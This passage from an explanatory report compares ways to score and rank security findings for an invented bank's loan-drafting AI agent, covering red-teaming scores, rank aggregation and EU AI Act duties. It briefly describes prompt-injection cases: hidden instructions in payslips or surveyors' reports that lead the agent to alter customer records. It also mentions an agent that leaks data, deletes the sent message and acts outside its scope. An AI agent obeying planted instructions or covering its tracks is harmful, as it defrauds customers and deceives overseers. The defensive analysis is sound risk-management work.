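Aviv and colleagues rated eight of the 48 threats high and built working attacks that cover all eight. The attacks are good evidence that those threats are real, but not that the other 40 are less dangerous. Their evaluation also includes a study of whether eight experts, working independently, assign the same severity bands. This tests consistency, but experts can agree on a score that has little to do with harm. There seems to be no published test of whether findings with higher AIVSS scores lead to more attacks or greater losses.

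OWASP advises that if the agent's powers account for most of a high score, the better remedy is to restrict the agent, for example by narrowing its tools or requiring human approval. This advice is useful even without the score. At the bank, it supports fixing B, the tool with wider permissions than it needs.

### Scores from attacks that worked

Tools that attack AI systems automatically can base a score on what happened in the test. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, describe one from Microsoft Research, in which one language model writes attacks, the target responds, and another model judges the result. If the target fails, the judge rates severity $S$, reach $B$ and repeatability $R$ from 1 to 5, and its own confidence $c$ from 0 to 1. With the default weights, the score is

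$$0.35S + 0.25B + 0.20R + 0.20 \times 5c$$

A score of 4.2 or more gets the top priority, P0. P1 starts at 3.2 and P2 at 2.0, and anything lower is P3. Suppose the judge gives finding A, the hidden instruction, 4 for severity, 3 for reach and 5 for repeatability, with a confidence of 0.9. The score is 4.05, so A is P1.

Repeatability and confidence together make up 40% of the score, which can produce odd results. A trivial failure (1 for severity and reach) that happens every time and that the judge is certain about scores 2.6. A failure with the maximum severity but narrow reach, which is hard to repeat and which the judge is only 20% sure about, scores 2.4. Because the score adds confidence to severity, it doesn't show which of the two is low. Somebody should investigate the severe failure before ranking it below the trivial one.

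Zhang and colleagues had six other models review 282 results. The reviewers largely agreed on whether the target had failed, but agreed less on the risk score. Results also depended on which model wrote the attacks. Against the same target, the average failure rate was 13% when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the attacks and 58% when GPT-5.5 did. Since any test the target passes gets a 0, a low average score may only mean the attacks were weak.

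*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a simpler scale for agents that use tools, with levels from L0 to L6 based on the worst action in the agent's log. An agent that ignores a planted instruction and does only what the user wanted gets L0. One that sends data to an outsider and then deletes the sent message gets L6, because the actions escalate. Fixed rules assign the levels, so two people with the same log get the same answer. The scale showed that under one defence, which seemed to stop every attack, the agent had still acted outside its permitted scope. Language models that graded the same logs ranked them in much the same order as the rules, but tended to miss chains of escalating actions.

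The bank could use a scale like this to compare A with other attacks on the agent, but not to score C, which nobody has tried to exploit, or F, which involves no action by the agent.

### CORTEX: one number from five layers

CORTEX is more ambitious, because it is meant to cover failures of AI systems in general, and the law as well as security. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, drew on more than 1,200 recorded AI incidents to define 29 groups of weaknesses. To score a weakness, an assessor works through five layers:

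1. Multiply likelihood by impact, and pass the result through an exponential function that is supposed to reflect aversion to risk.
2. Adjust for how sensitive the setting is and for legal and governance requirements, such as those in the EU AI Act.
3. Adjust for technical exposure, which includes drift in the model's behaviour, traceability and openness to attack.
4. Adjust for where the organisation uses the system, and for the risk that remains after mitigation.
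5. Combine the results statistically and run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly varied inputs.

The simulation is the most useful part because it produces a range. If D scored between 4 and 8 and E between 5 and 7, the bank would know it had no good basis for ranking one above the other. But a simulation only shows how uncertain inputs affect the result, so the range is also a guess if the assessor guessed both the likelihood and how far off it might be.

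The incident records can't establish the likelihood either. They show what can go wrong, but they cover only failures that people noticed and reported, and they don't count the similar systems that ran without trouble. Nobody can therefore use them to calculate the probability that a particular loan agent will fail.

Combining law and security in one number can also count the same problem twice. D (no logs) could get a higher score under governance, because the law requires logs, and again under technical exposure, because nobody can trace what the agent did. The bank might want to give D extra weight for breaking the law, but it should do so deliberately. A reader also can't tell from a single number whether D is dangerous, illegal or both.

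### Two formulas for combining existing scores

Hellsten and colleagues, whose power-grid data showed how far scores disagree, propose two ways to combine CVSS, EPSS and SSVC. Since SSVC produces actions, they first replace the actions with numbers: 2 for Track, 5 for Track*, 8 for Attend and 10 for Act. One formula is a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1:

$$\text{Risk score} = w_1 \times \text{CVSS} + w_2 \times \text{EPSS} + w_3 \times \text{SSVC}$$

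The other starts from CVSS and adjusts it:

$$\text{Priority score} = \text{CVSS} \times \frac{\text{SSVC}}{10} \times (1 + \text{EPSS})$$

As printed, the weighted sum mixes scales. CVSS and SSVC go up to 10, while EPSS goes up to 1. With equal weights, the difference between a flaw that attackers are certain to exploit and one they never will counts for no more than one CVSS point. Hellsten and colleagues suggest that organisations worried about immediate threats could give EPSS a higher weight, but with a weight of 0.8 it would add at most 0.8 to the total, less than the 1 point CVSS could add with a weight of 0.1. Multiplying EPSS by 10 before applying the weights would fix this.

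The priority score has a different problem, as two made-up flaws show:

| CVSS | SSVC | EPSS | Priority score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 | Track (2) | 0.03 | 9.8 × 0.2 × 1.03 ≈ 2.0 |
| 6.5 | Act (10) | 0.70 | 6.5 × 1.0 × 1.70 ≈ 11.1 |

The order is sensible, because attackers are much more likely to exploit the 6.5 flaw and SSVC calls for urgent action on it. But 11.1 is above the CVSS maximum of 10, and the formula can produce scores as high as 20. The scores are fine for sorting, but they cause problems if somebody applies the CVSS bands to them and labels everything from 9 upwards critical.

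SSVC has the most influence on the priority score, since going from Track to Act multiplies it by five, while EPSS can at most double it. For C, CISA's tree gave Track* or Attend, depending on whether attackers could reliably automate the attack. If C has an EPSS score of 0.03, its priority score is 5.0 with Track* and 8.1 with Attend. Someone who sees only the 8.1 can't tell that it depends on one yes-or-no answer.

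The inputs also overlap. Hellsten and colleagues derived two of the SSVC answers from CVSS, so the formula counts part of CVSS twice. Evidence of exploitation can also affect both EPSS and SSVC. Hellsten and colleagues describe both formulas as heuristics and leave testing to future work. They also mention a similar proposal by Pinaev that combines CVSS, EPSS, evidence of known exploitation and importance to the business. That proposal still needs a large-scale test too.

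### The case against arithmetic on ordinal ratings

Most of these formulas add or multiply ratings that only indicate order. For example, nothing about SSVC makes 2 a better number for the label Track than 3, but the choice can change the ranking. Suppose one flaw has a CVSS score of 9.8, an EPSS score of 0.03 and the label Track, and another has a CVSS score of 4.5, an EPSS score of 0 and the label Track*. If Track is 2, their priority scores are about 2.0 and 2.3, so the second flaw ranks higher. If Track is 3, the scores are about 3.0 and 2.3, so the first flaw ranks higher.

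In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox raises a broader objection to risk matrices, which are grids of likelihood against severity where each cell has a colour or number for the combined risk. He showed that a risk matrix can rate the smaller of two risks higher, and can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes.

If a matrix starts medium likelihood at 10% and counts losses from €10,000 to €100,000 as medium severity, it ranks an 11% chance of losing €11,000 above a 9% chance of losing €99,000. Both risks are medium on severity, but the first is medium on likelihood and the second is low. The first has an expected loss of €1,210 and the second €8,910. Cox found that a matrix can do worse than chance when likelier events tend to be less damaging.

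Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute made a similar criticism of CVSS in *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), arguing that nobody had properly justified its formula. The formula converts an analyst's ordered ratings, such as "none", "low" and "high", into numbers and does arithmetic on them. SSVC, which came from the same institute a year later, avoids the arithmetic. For CVSS 4.0, FIRST partly addressed the criticism by having experts compare combinations of ratings and basing the scores on the resulting order. AIVSS then adds ten new ordinal ratings to those in CVSS.

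The best argument for using a single score is that people often judge worse without a formula. They may forget a factor, give in to the most insistent colleague or judge the same case differently on different days. The psychologist Robyn Dawes reported in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that adding up a few relevant measurements, even with equal weights, often predicts outcomes better than expert judgement. A rough score that everyone calculates the same way is also easy to check.

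This is a good argument for a simple score, but it only partly applies to AI findings. Researchers in Dawes's field could compare predictions with outcomes and drop measurements that didn't help. Nobody has the outcome records to do this for hidden instructions in payslips, let alone for missing override procedures.

The objection also matters less when one finding is at least as bad as another on every rating. Any formula that only adds positively weighted ratings will then rank it at least as high, whatever numbers stand for the words. The choice of numbers can change the order when one finding is more severe and the other is more likely. People most want a formula to decide these cases, but the ratings provide the least basis for ranking them.

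When Jacobs and colleagues introduced EPSS in 2019, they considered combining it with CVSS, but suggested that it may be better to read the two side by side. For C, the bank would write "severity 9.8, exploitation probability 0.03, internal network only". This is harder to sort than a single number, but a manager can see at once why C might wait. The bank could also combine the findings' positions on each list instead of their scores.

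### Choosing the weights

If the bank does want a weighted score, someone has to choose the weights. OWASP chose equal weights for the ten factors in AIVSS. Zhang and colleagues call their default weights just one possible policy. They suggest that severity could get more weight for a consumer product, reach for a business system, and repeatability for a repeated audit.

A more systematic method is the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. People compare two criteria at a time and say how many times as important one is as the other, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. Suppose the bank's managers decide that severity is twice as important as likelihood and four times as important as reach, and that likelihood is three times as important as reach. One common way to get the weights is to take the geometric mean of each criterion's comparisons, including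 its comparison with itself:

$$g_i = \left(\prod_{j=1}^{n} a_{ij}\right)^{1/n} \qquad w_i = \frac{g_i}{\sum_k g_k}$$

Here criterion $i$ is $a_{ij}$ times as important as criterion $j$. The geometric mean for severity is $(1 \times 2 \times 4)^{1/3} = 2$. For likelihood it is $(\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 \times 3)^{1/3} \approx 1.14$, and for reach $(\tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 1)^{1/3} \approx 0.44$. Dividing each mean by the sum of all three gives weights of 0.56 for severity, 0.32 for likelihood and 0.12 for reach.

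The comparisons are slightly inconsistent. If severity is twice as important as likelihood, and likelihood is three times as important as reach, then severity should be six times as important as reach, not four. The method includes a check for this, and the inconsistency here is small enough to accept. A large one would be a reason to ask the managers what they meant.

Passing the check shows only that the managers were consistent. The meaning of "twice as important" is still unclear because it depends on the range of each scale, as the trouble with EPSS in the weighted sum shows. It works better to ask the managers to make a concrete choice, such as whether they would rather prevent one altered mortgage record or ten altered phone numbers.

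Weights can also come from data. IronMiner, Lockheed Martin's proprietary score, uses a statistical model that learned which features of a software flaw are associated with an entry in CISA's catalog of exploited flaws. According to Hellsten and colleagues, its developers narrowed thousands of possible features down to 26, and the score identifies 87.3% of the catalog's high-threat flaws. That figure may overstate the score's performance because the model learned from the same catalog, but its weights are at least related to real attacks. The bank couldn't do the same for A, B, D, E or F, because no comparable catalog records which of those findings led to harm.

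### Estimating the loss in money

Money avoids the ordinal problem, because €20,000 really is twice €10,000. The usual calculation is

$$\text{Expected yearly loss} = \text{attempts per year} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{average loss}$$

Suppose the bank expects 20 doctored documents a year, thinks 30% would succeed, and puts the average loss at €4,000. Finding A then costs €24,000 a year. For C, a 0.5% chance of a €1,500,000 loss comes to €7,500, so A ranks above C even though C has the "critical" score.

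Some of the data for this easy calculation are hard to get. The bank can measure the success rate by testing the agent repeatedly, and its staff can estimate what it costs to find and correct an altered record, but the number of attempts is mostly a guess. If it could be anywhere from 2 to 100, the yearly loss from A is between €2,400 and €120,000, and the bank can't tell whether A is worse than C. The bank should write down the range, because €24,000 on its own looks more certain than it is. For E (fine-tuning data of unknown origin), the bank doesn't know whether anyone has planted anything in the data, and a range that reflects this uncertainty might be too wide to use.

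A finding's score also depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose the bank refuses 30 suitable applicants a year because it has no procedure for overriding the agent's mistakes, and each applicant pays €1,500 more for a loan elsewhere. F then causes €45,000 of harm a year, more than the central estimate for A, but the bank bears almost none of it, so F will look nearly harmless if the bank counts only its own losses.

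### Scoring a missing safeguard or an unmet duty

A missing safeguard does no damage by itself, so the natural way to value it is to compare losses with and without it. Suppose logs would help staff find altered records sooner and reduce the average loss in an attack like A from €4,000 to €2,500. With six successful attacks a year, the missing logs cost the bank €9,000 a year. Logs would also help with other incidents, so D's total should be higher.

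That €9,000 depends on A. If the bank stopped hidden instructions from working, logs would save nothing on such attacks. The bank also shouldn't add D's €9,000 to A's €24,000, because the larger figure already includes it.

Without usable figures, the bank can rate a missing safeguard by the severity and likelihood of the worst realistic event it would have prevented or limited. For D, that might be months of wrong changes to customer records that nobody can reconstruct. Assessors should write down the event they considered, because a "high" rating for D means little without it. If they can't name a plausible event, "not scored" is more accurate than 0, which would make the finding look harmless in a spreadsheet.

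An unmet duty needs two entries. The first is a score for the harm, like any other finding's. The second records whether the duty is met or unmet and the date from which it applies. The bank should not price the duty at the expected fine, because breaking the law would then look worthwhile whenever a fine is unlikely. It also should not convert "unmet" into a 10 to fit the scale. D, E and F would then all outrank C's 9.8, and readers could not tell from the scores that the legal team had never rated their danger.

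## Can the separate rankings be combined as votes?

The invented bank could treat its four lists as ballots instead of looking for a common score. Rank aggregation combines several orderings into one using only the positions on each, so nobody has to decide how many CVSS points a NIST priority is worth. It began with elections, and search engines later used it to merge results from several sources. *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web* (Dwork, Kumar and colleagues, 2001) worked out much of the theory for search and also addressed the bank's main difficulty, which is how to handle items missing from some lists.

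### Three ways to count

The **Borda count**, which Jean-Charles de Borda published in 1781, gives a finding one point for every finding below it on a list and ranks the findings by their total points. With six findings, first place earns 5 points and last place 0. The bank adds one point to every place to reserve 0 for findings missing from a list, so first to fourth place earn 6, 5, 4 and 3 points. The extra point doesn't change the order when the lists are complete. The three legal duties tied for first split the points for the top three places equally, so each gets 5.

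| | Threat-based | Control-based | Vulnerability-based | Regulatory | Total | Average where listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: hidden instructions | 6 | – | 5 | – | 11 | 5.5 |
| B: wide permissions | 5 | 6 | 4 | – | 15 | 5.0 |
| C: library flaw | 3 | – | 6 | – | 9 | 4.5 |
| D: no logs | – | 5 | – | 5 | 10 | 5.0 |
| E: data of unknown origin | 4 | 4 | – | 5 | 13 | 4.3 |
| F: no override procedure | – | 3 | – | 5 | 8 | 4.0 |

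Ranking by total gives the order B, E, A, D, C, F. Ranking by average puts A first, ties B and D for second, and drops E to fifth.

**Kemeny's method**, which the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959, ignores points and looks at pairs. A merged order disagrees with a list whenever it puts two findings the opposite way round. If $D(\sigma, \tau_i)$ is the number of such pairs between the merged order $\sigma$ and list $\tau_i$, the method picks the order that minimises

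$$K(\sigma) = \sum_{i} D(\sigma, \tau_i)$$

The bank counts only pairs that a team put in order. The threat-based and control-based lists have six each, the vulnerability-based list has three, and the regulatory list has none because everything on it is tied. The best order is A, B, D, E, then C and F in either order. It contradicts two of the 15 judgements, namely that C is worse than A and that C is worse than B. No order can contradict fewer, because the threat-based team ranked both of those pairs the other way round.

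C's low place is very fragile, though. Moving C from last to first would raise the number of contradicted judgements from two to three, and only because the threat-based team put E above C.

Kemeny's method is also hard to use on long lists. Dwork and colleagues showed that finding the best order is NP-hard even with four lists, which means no known method is guaranteed to find it quickly when the lists are long. Six findings have only 720 possible orders, so a computer can try them all, but 50 findings have about $3 \times 10^{64}$. Ali and Meila compared 104 algorithms and combinations of algorithms in *Experiments with Kemeny Ranking*. They recommend different ones depending on whether the lists have a strong consensus, a weak one or none, and offer a quick test to tell which case applies.

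Dwork and colleagues describe a shortcut that takes little computation. It starts from an order that is easy to calculate, such as Borda's, and inserts the findings one at a time from the top. Each new finding moves up as long as it ranks higher than the finding directly above it in most of the lists that compare the two. If the bank starts from its Borda order, A moves above E and B, and D moves above E. The result is A, B, D, E, C, F, which is one of the two Kemeny orders.

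**Reciprocal rank fusion** is much newer. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, introduced it for merging search results. Each list that contains an item adds

$$\frac{1}{60 + \text{rank}}$$

to its score. With the tied duties at rank 2, the bank's scores are 0.0484 for B, 0.0479 for E, 0.0325 for A, 0.0323 for D, 0.0320 for C and 0.0318 for F, which is the same order as the Borda totals.

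The scores fall into two groups, about 0.048 for the findings on three lists and about 0.032 for those on two. Because 60 is so much larger than the ranks, a finding's score depends mostly on how many lists include it. On longer lists, a finding ranked 31st on three would outscore one ranked first on only two.

The 60 comes from a pilot test in which Cormack and colleagues merged the results of 30 versions of a search system. They found that 60 was close to the best value and that the exact choice was not critical. That may hold for long lists of web pages, but for the bank a smaller constant changes the order. With 0 instead of 60, the scores are 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, and the order becomes B, A, C, E, D, F. This is an older voting method called the Dowdall rule. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), which applies voting rules to AI benchmarks, recommends Borda or Dowdall when every position matters, and notes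 that Dowdall gives more weight to the top positions.

### How E came second without ranking near the top

E (fine-tuning data of unknown origin) is third on two lists and ties for first with two other duties on the last. It still comes second in the Borda count because it appears on three lists, while A, C, D and F appear on two each.

The Borda count also puts B ahead of A, even though both teams that ranked the two put A first. B wins because the control-based team, which never tested for A, gave B another 6 points.

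The Borda count can overrule majorities even when every list is complete. The Marquis de Condorcet argued in 1785 that an option that wins a majority vote against each of the others should come first, but the Borda count doesn't guarantee this. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) studies a way of repeating the Borda count so that it respects such majorities. The repeated method loses some of Borda's consistency, the property that if two separate groups of voters both rank one option above another, the combined group does too.

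Combining the rankings as votes rewards a finding for being on several lists, which is usually reasonable for search results. Cormack and colleagues suggest that their method does well because a document can rise above more popular ones if one or two systems rank it highly. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) describes a memory system for AI agents that uses this method to merge four searches and treats a memory's appearance in several of them as extra evidence that it is relevant.

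At the bank, all three mentions of E come from the same empty column, so they count as one piece of evidence. E is on three lists because a missing record of origin can count as an opening for an attacker, a missing safeguard and an unmet duty. This makes E easy to find with different frameworks, but no more dangerous.

C has the opposite problem. The vulnerability-based team put it first, but with the usual settings it finishes fourth by average and fifth or last in the other three counts. The low place might be right, since outsiders can't easily reach the library on the internal network. But the counting methods don't take that into account, and C would have fallen just as far if it had been open to the whole internet and two teams had failed to look for it.

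Averaging over only the lists that contain a finding removes the advantage of appearing on many lists, but it favors findings that few teams looked for. If one team reported a seventh finding and ranked it first, and no other team had looked for it, its average would be the highest possible. A finding that four teams had examined could match it only if all four ranked it first.

### What is an absence worth?

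Dwork and colleagues distinguish two kinds of incomplete list. On a top-*d* list, such as a search engine's first 100 results, the missing items are known to rank below the ones shown. On a partial list, the missing items may never have been considered, so they could belong anywhere. Giving an absent finding 0 points treats every list as a top-*d* list. It also scores the finding below last place out of six, which would be worth 1 point.

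Reciprocal rank fusion adds up an item's scores across lists, so an item missing from one list is at a disadvantage to items that appear in it. *Hindsight is 20/20* nevertheless describes the method as robust to missing items, because a list that lacks one adds nothing "rather than penalizing it". The disadvantage matters little when all the searches cover the same memories, but the bank's teams looked for different things.

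Most findings missing from one of the bank's lists are missing because the team hadn't tested for them or because they didn't fit its framework. Only C's absence from the control-based list comes close to a low rating, and the team was rating the update process rather than the flaw.

The bank can see how much this matters by giving every absence $x$ points instead of 0. A, C, D and F are each absent from two lists, so their totals rise by $2x$. B and E are each absent from one list, so their totals rise by $x$.

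| Points for an absence | Borda order |
|---|---|
| 0 | B, E, A, D, C, F |
| 2.5 | B, A, E, D, C, F |
| 3.5 | B, A, D, E, C, F |
| 4.5 | A, B, D, C, E, F |

The value 3.5 is the average of the points for all six places, so it is a natural choice when the bank doesn't know why a finding is missing. With this value, E drops from second to fourth, even though the underlying rankings are the same in every row of the table. The first four places then match the Kemeny order, except that A and B are swapped.

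Dwork and colleagues mention another proposal, which is to share a list's unused points equally among the findings it lacks. On the threat-based list, D and F would get 1.5 points each. The order is the same as when absent findings get 0 points, but E's lead over A shrinks from 2 points to half a point. This method still assumes that every absent finding belongs below every listed one. Dwork and colleagues warn that any rule for scoring missing items gives bad results in some cases.

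Kemeny's method works better here because it can skip pairs that no team compared. But the order of those pairs then depends on other comparisons. No team compared A with D, for example, and A ends up above D only because two teams put A above B and another team, which hadn't considered A, put B above D. If the bank instead treats any finding a team left out as ranked below the ones it listed, A and B keep the first two places in the Kemeny order, but several orders of the other four become equally good.

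It would be better to fill the gaps. Six findings on four lists make 24 places, and 14 are filled, which leaves ten questions to ask. The control-based team, for example, can look at the evidence for A and say where it belongs. This would take far less time than choosing a formula. Some answers will be "we can't rank that", which is fine as long as the bank records it and doesn't turn it into a number. *Perspectives on risk prioritization of data center vulnerabilities using rank aggregation* (Grisci, Kuhn and colleagues, 2022) also describes complete lists as the ideal case for these methods. Complete lists are easier to produce for data center vulnerabilities because software can sort every known flaw by each measure.

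### Ties

Grisci and colleagues describe four ways to number tied items. If three findings tie for first place, they can all get rank 1 (the best they could have had), rank 3 (the worst), or rank 2 (the average). The fourth way also gives them all rank 1, but gives the next finding rank 2 instead of rank 4.

The bank gave the tied duties their average rank, worth 5 points each. Rank 1 would have given each duty 6 points, and D would have tied with A at 11. Rank 3 would have given each duty 4 points, and D would have fallen to 9, level with C. Grisci and colleagues prefer the average because it preserves the places of the untied items and makes the tie visible.

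For the bank, the convention matters less than whether to count the regulatory list. The legal team had no basis for ordering D, E and F, yet its list adds 15 points to their totals that don't reflect a judgement about danger. Without the list, the Borda order is B, A, C, E, D, F, so E falls from second to fourth and C rises from fifth to third. Kemeny's method is unaffected by the list, because a list of ties contains no ordered pairs.

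Ties cause more trouble on long lists, especially at the point where a team stops working down the list. In the study by Koscinski and colleagues, ties put 198 flaws in the CVSS top 20. A team that can examine only 20 needs a rule for choosing among them, and the rule may matter more than the score. *Ties at the Top* (2026) studies this problem by comparing how well CVSS and EPSS pick out flaws that later enter CISA's catalog when a team can examine only a fixed number.

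### What Arrow's theorem rules out

It would be convenient if somebody could prove that one counting method was best. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method for combining rankings of three or more items can always meet three conditions that sound modest. As Grisci and colleagues put them, they are:

- No dictator: the result isn't always the same as one particular voter's list.
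- Unanimity: if every voter puts X above Y, the result does too.
- Independence: the order of X and Y in the result depends only on how the voters order those two, not on where they put anything else.

Majority votes on pairs of findings can conflict with one another. Suppose three teams rank three findings as X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. Two of the three teams put X above Y, two put Y above Z, and two put Z above X. Any combined ranking therefore contradicts at least one of these majorities.

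The Borda count does not satisfy independence. If the threat-based team moved C from fourth to second, C's total would rise from 9 to 11 and pass D's 10, even though no list compares C with D. That seems harmless, because the team has learned something about C. It is less welcome that fixing one finding can change the order of the others. If the bank fixes C and recounts the other five findings, with 5 points for first place, E and A go from 13 and 11 to a tie on 10. The bank could avoid confusion by telling people in advance that a recount may change the order of the remaining work.

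By Arrow's theorem, every method will break a condition for some possible set of lists, though not necessarily for the lists at hand, so the theorem doesn't imply that all merged rankings are arbitrary. If the bank's teams all agreed, any sensible method would return their order. The theorem also doesn't support always following one framework, since that framework would be the dictator that the first condition excludes.

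The theorem also applies only to methods that use nothing but the order of the findings. The bank knows much more than that, including that the attack in A worked and that C is on an internal network. Arrow also assumed that every voter ranks every item, so his theorem doesn't explain most of the bank's trouble. The Borda count always respects unanimity on complete lists, but it can violate unanimity when the lists have gaps, as it does when B beats A.

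### Frameworks that copy from each other

One argument for voting is statistical. Suppose a correct order exists, and each list is a copy of it in which every pair has the same chance, below one half, of being swapped by mistake. Dwork and colleagues explain that the Kemeny order is then the one most likely to have produced the lists. The other teams tend to outvote a mistake that only one team makes.

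The argument depends on two conditions that the bank doesn't meet. One is that all the teams are trying to find the same correct order. The team that put C first and the team that put it last were answering different questions, and neither made a mistake, so a vote has no error to remove.

The other is that the teams' mistakes are independent. Suppose the vulnerability-based team runs a second scanner that uses the same CVSS scores, applies the same OWASP list to A and B, and gets C, A, B again. The bank now has five lists but no new information. Even so, C rises from fifth to third in the Borda count, and E falls from second to fourth. In the Kemeny order, C moves from last place to first.

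Frameworks can share sources in ways that are less obvious than counting one scan twice. OWASP's two lists overlap, and crosswalks encourage each framework's users to adopt the others' categories. CERT/CC would like more SSVC decision tables that take parts of a CVSS score as inputs. With such a table, an analyst who overestimates how easy a flaw is to exploit could raise it on both the CVSS and SSVC lists, and the agreement would look like confirmation.

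Dwork and colleagues faced a similar problem with web pages designed to fool search engines. They point out that a page that fools fewer than half of the engines can be outvoted, but no way of combining the results will help if it fools most of them.

The bank should therefore check where each ranking came from before it counts votes. Lists that are based on the same scores or the same published order should together count as one vote.

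A count can still help the bank decide what to discuss. In every count of the original four lists, B is first or second and A is third or higher, so there is little point in arguing about whether they belong near the top. C ranges from third place to last and E from second to fifth, and the bank would do better to settle these two by looking at the evidence than by choosing a counting method. An order based on evidence is also easier to defend to the people doing the work. *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (Bredereck, Boehmer and Peters) describes Kemeny's method as the benchmark for combining rankings, but lists as drawbacks that it is hard to compute and that its output is hard to explain.

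### Results on security data

Most tests of these methods come from search, where people can check the merged order against documents already judged relevant. Cormack and colleagues found that reciprocal rank fusion beat a majority-vote method by about 4% to 5% on average. That is good evidence for using reciprocal rank fusion in a search engine, but security teams rarely have an equivalent set of right answers. The few published tests on security data concern ordinary software and privacy.

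*Multi-objective prioritization for data center vulnerability remediation* (Colombelli, Matter and colleagues, 2022), which shares several authors with the review by Grisci and colleagues, applied the Borda count to 64,409 flaws on 3,583 machines and other assets at a large company. It ranked the flaws by risk, by age and by the importance of the affected application, and combined the three rankings using more than 100 sets of weights. An algorithm then started from these combined rankings, repeatedly varied the orders and kept the better ones.

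They then counted how many flaws the company would have to fix, working down the list, before the averages of all three measures fell by a given amount. For a 5% fall, sorting by one measure and breaking ties with the others took at least 48,170 fixes. The better of two algorithms took about 17,800 without the special starting points and 15,000 with them. For a 30% fall, every method required fixing almost all the flaws.

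It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from Borda, because the starting points also included the best orders for each single measure and some random orders, and Colombelli and colleagues didn't report how the Borda orders did alone. The other algorithm gained little or nothing from the same starting points. Success also meant reducing the three measures that went into the ranking, so the result doesn't show that the company would have suffered fewer attacks.

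Peter Mell of NIST presented a method closer to Kemeny's in *The Generation of Software Security Scoring Systems Leveraging Human Expert Opinion* (2021). People compare two items at a time until the software can put all the items in order. To merge several people's orders, the software counts the votes on each pair and turns opposing votes into votes for "equal". It then builds the merged order, starting with the pairs that have the strongest agreement and leaving out any that contradict those already included. All the lists must contain the same items, so the bank couldn't use the method until it had filled the gaps in its lists.

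Three researchers, none of them an experienced vulnerability analyst, each ordered 65 types of software flaw three times. Of the 2,080 pairs, 121 ended in a tied vote and 219 contradicted pairs with stronger support. The software still produced a complete order from all nine orderings combined. When it merged each person's three orderings separately, it failed to produce a complete order for two of them.

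Mell also had a privacy professional rank 100 privacy safeguards twice for a company introducing a system to notify staff of exposure to COVID-19. These safeguards are closer to the ones the bank is missing than a list of software flaws is. Merging the two rankings left four safeguards without a definite place. Mell suggests that two sets of votes may be too few, since there is no third to break a tie. He also says that nobody can prove the resulting priorities accurate, because there is nothing to measure them against.

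A larger study, *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022), merged rankings by 12 experts from the group that maintains CVSS. The experts ranked 66 types of flaw, which together cover 90% of published flaws. The study then found the scores closest to CVSS 3.1 that fit the merged ranking. These differed from the CVSS 3.1 scores by only 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. Jonathan Spring, who co-wrote the study, had criticised the CVSS formula in 2018 for lacking a justification.

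The study shows that voting can recover a view that a group of experts largely shares, and that the CVSS formula reflects that view quite well. It doesn't show whether the view is right. The conditions were also much better than the bank's, because 12 people answered the same question about the same complete set of items.

No published study seems to have tested any of these methods on security findings about an AI system. The nearest use is in *RESCUE* (2025), which helps language models write secure code by retrieving security knowledge for them and merging the search results with reciprocal rank fusion. It first drops results that fall below a minimum relevance. With one small model, dropping them raised the share of programs that were both secure and correct at the first attempt from 57.2% to 64.8%, and with another from 54.8% to 56.2%. The weak results had apparently been adding noise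 to the ranking. The bank can't drop weak results as a search tool safely can, because it has to keep every finding, including one that a single team put near the bottom of its list.

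## Where do legal duties belong in the ranking?

Finding F, the missing procedure for overriding the invented bank's agent, came last or joint last when the bank counted its four lists as votes. But the EU AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems like this one, and that duty applies even if security teams ranked the finding low or never looked at it. The same goes for D (no logs) and E (fine-tuning data of unknown origin). To place these findings in its plan, the bank needs to know why the Act covers the agent, what it requires, and when those requirements take effect.

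### The Act classifies systems by purpose

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains that this classification depends on what the system is for. Nobody measures the risk of the particular system. A system is high-risk if it belongs to certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its purpose is on a list of uses called Annex III.

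The list includes systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness or setting their credit scores, except those for detecting fraud, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The bank's agent drafts creditworthiness assessments, so it is high-risk.

The European Commission's *Essential Services* classifies a system as high-risk if it scores someone's income and payment behaviour to support a mortgage decision. It excludes systems that only value the house or help applicants fill in the form. Suppose the bank had a second agent that valued houses from surveyors' reports and, like the first, obeyed hidden instructions. A fraudster could exploit this to inflate a valuation by €200,000, but the agent still wouldn't be high-risk under this entry.

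The bank can't easily argue that its agent isn't high-risk. *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists exceptions for modest uses, such as narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work. None of them applies to a system that profiles people, and an automated assessment of someone's finances almost certainly counts as profiling. Having a loan officer make the final decision doesn't help, because human involvement doesn't change the system's purpose, as Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* points out. According to William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services*, a system with one high-risk use among several functions is high-risk as a whole. The agent's record-changing function therefore comes under the same rules as its credit assessments.

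Both law firms interpret the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which are not binding. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported in *Draft high risk guidelines* that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, so the bank should check its classification against that version.

### The duties behind D, E and F

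Most of the relevant duties fall on the provider, whoever develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. We assume here that the bank built the agent itself, so it is both the provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system). If it had bought the agent, D and E would mainly be the vendor's responsibility, and the bank would have to get the vendor to fix them.

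D falls under the rule on record-keeping, which an agent that leaves no log can't meet. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people monitor the system in use and spot situations in which it becomes dangerous.

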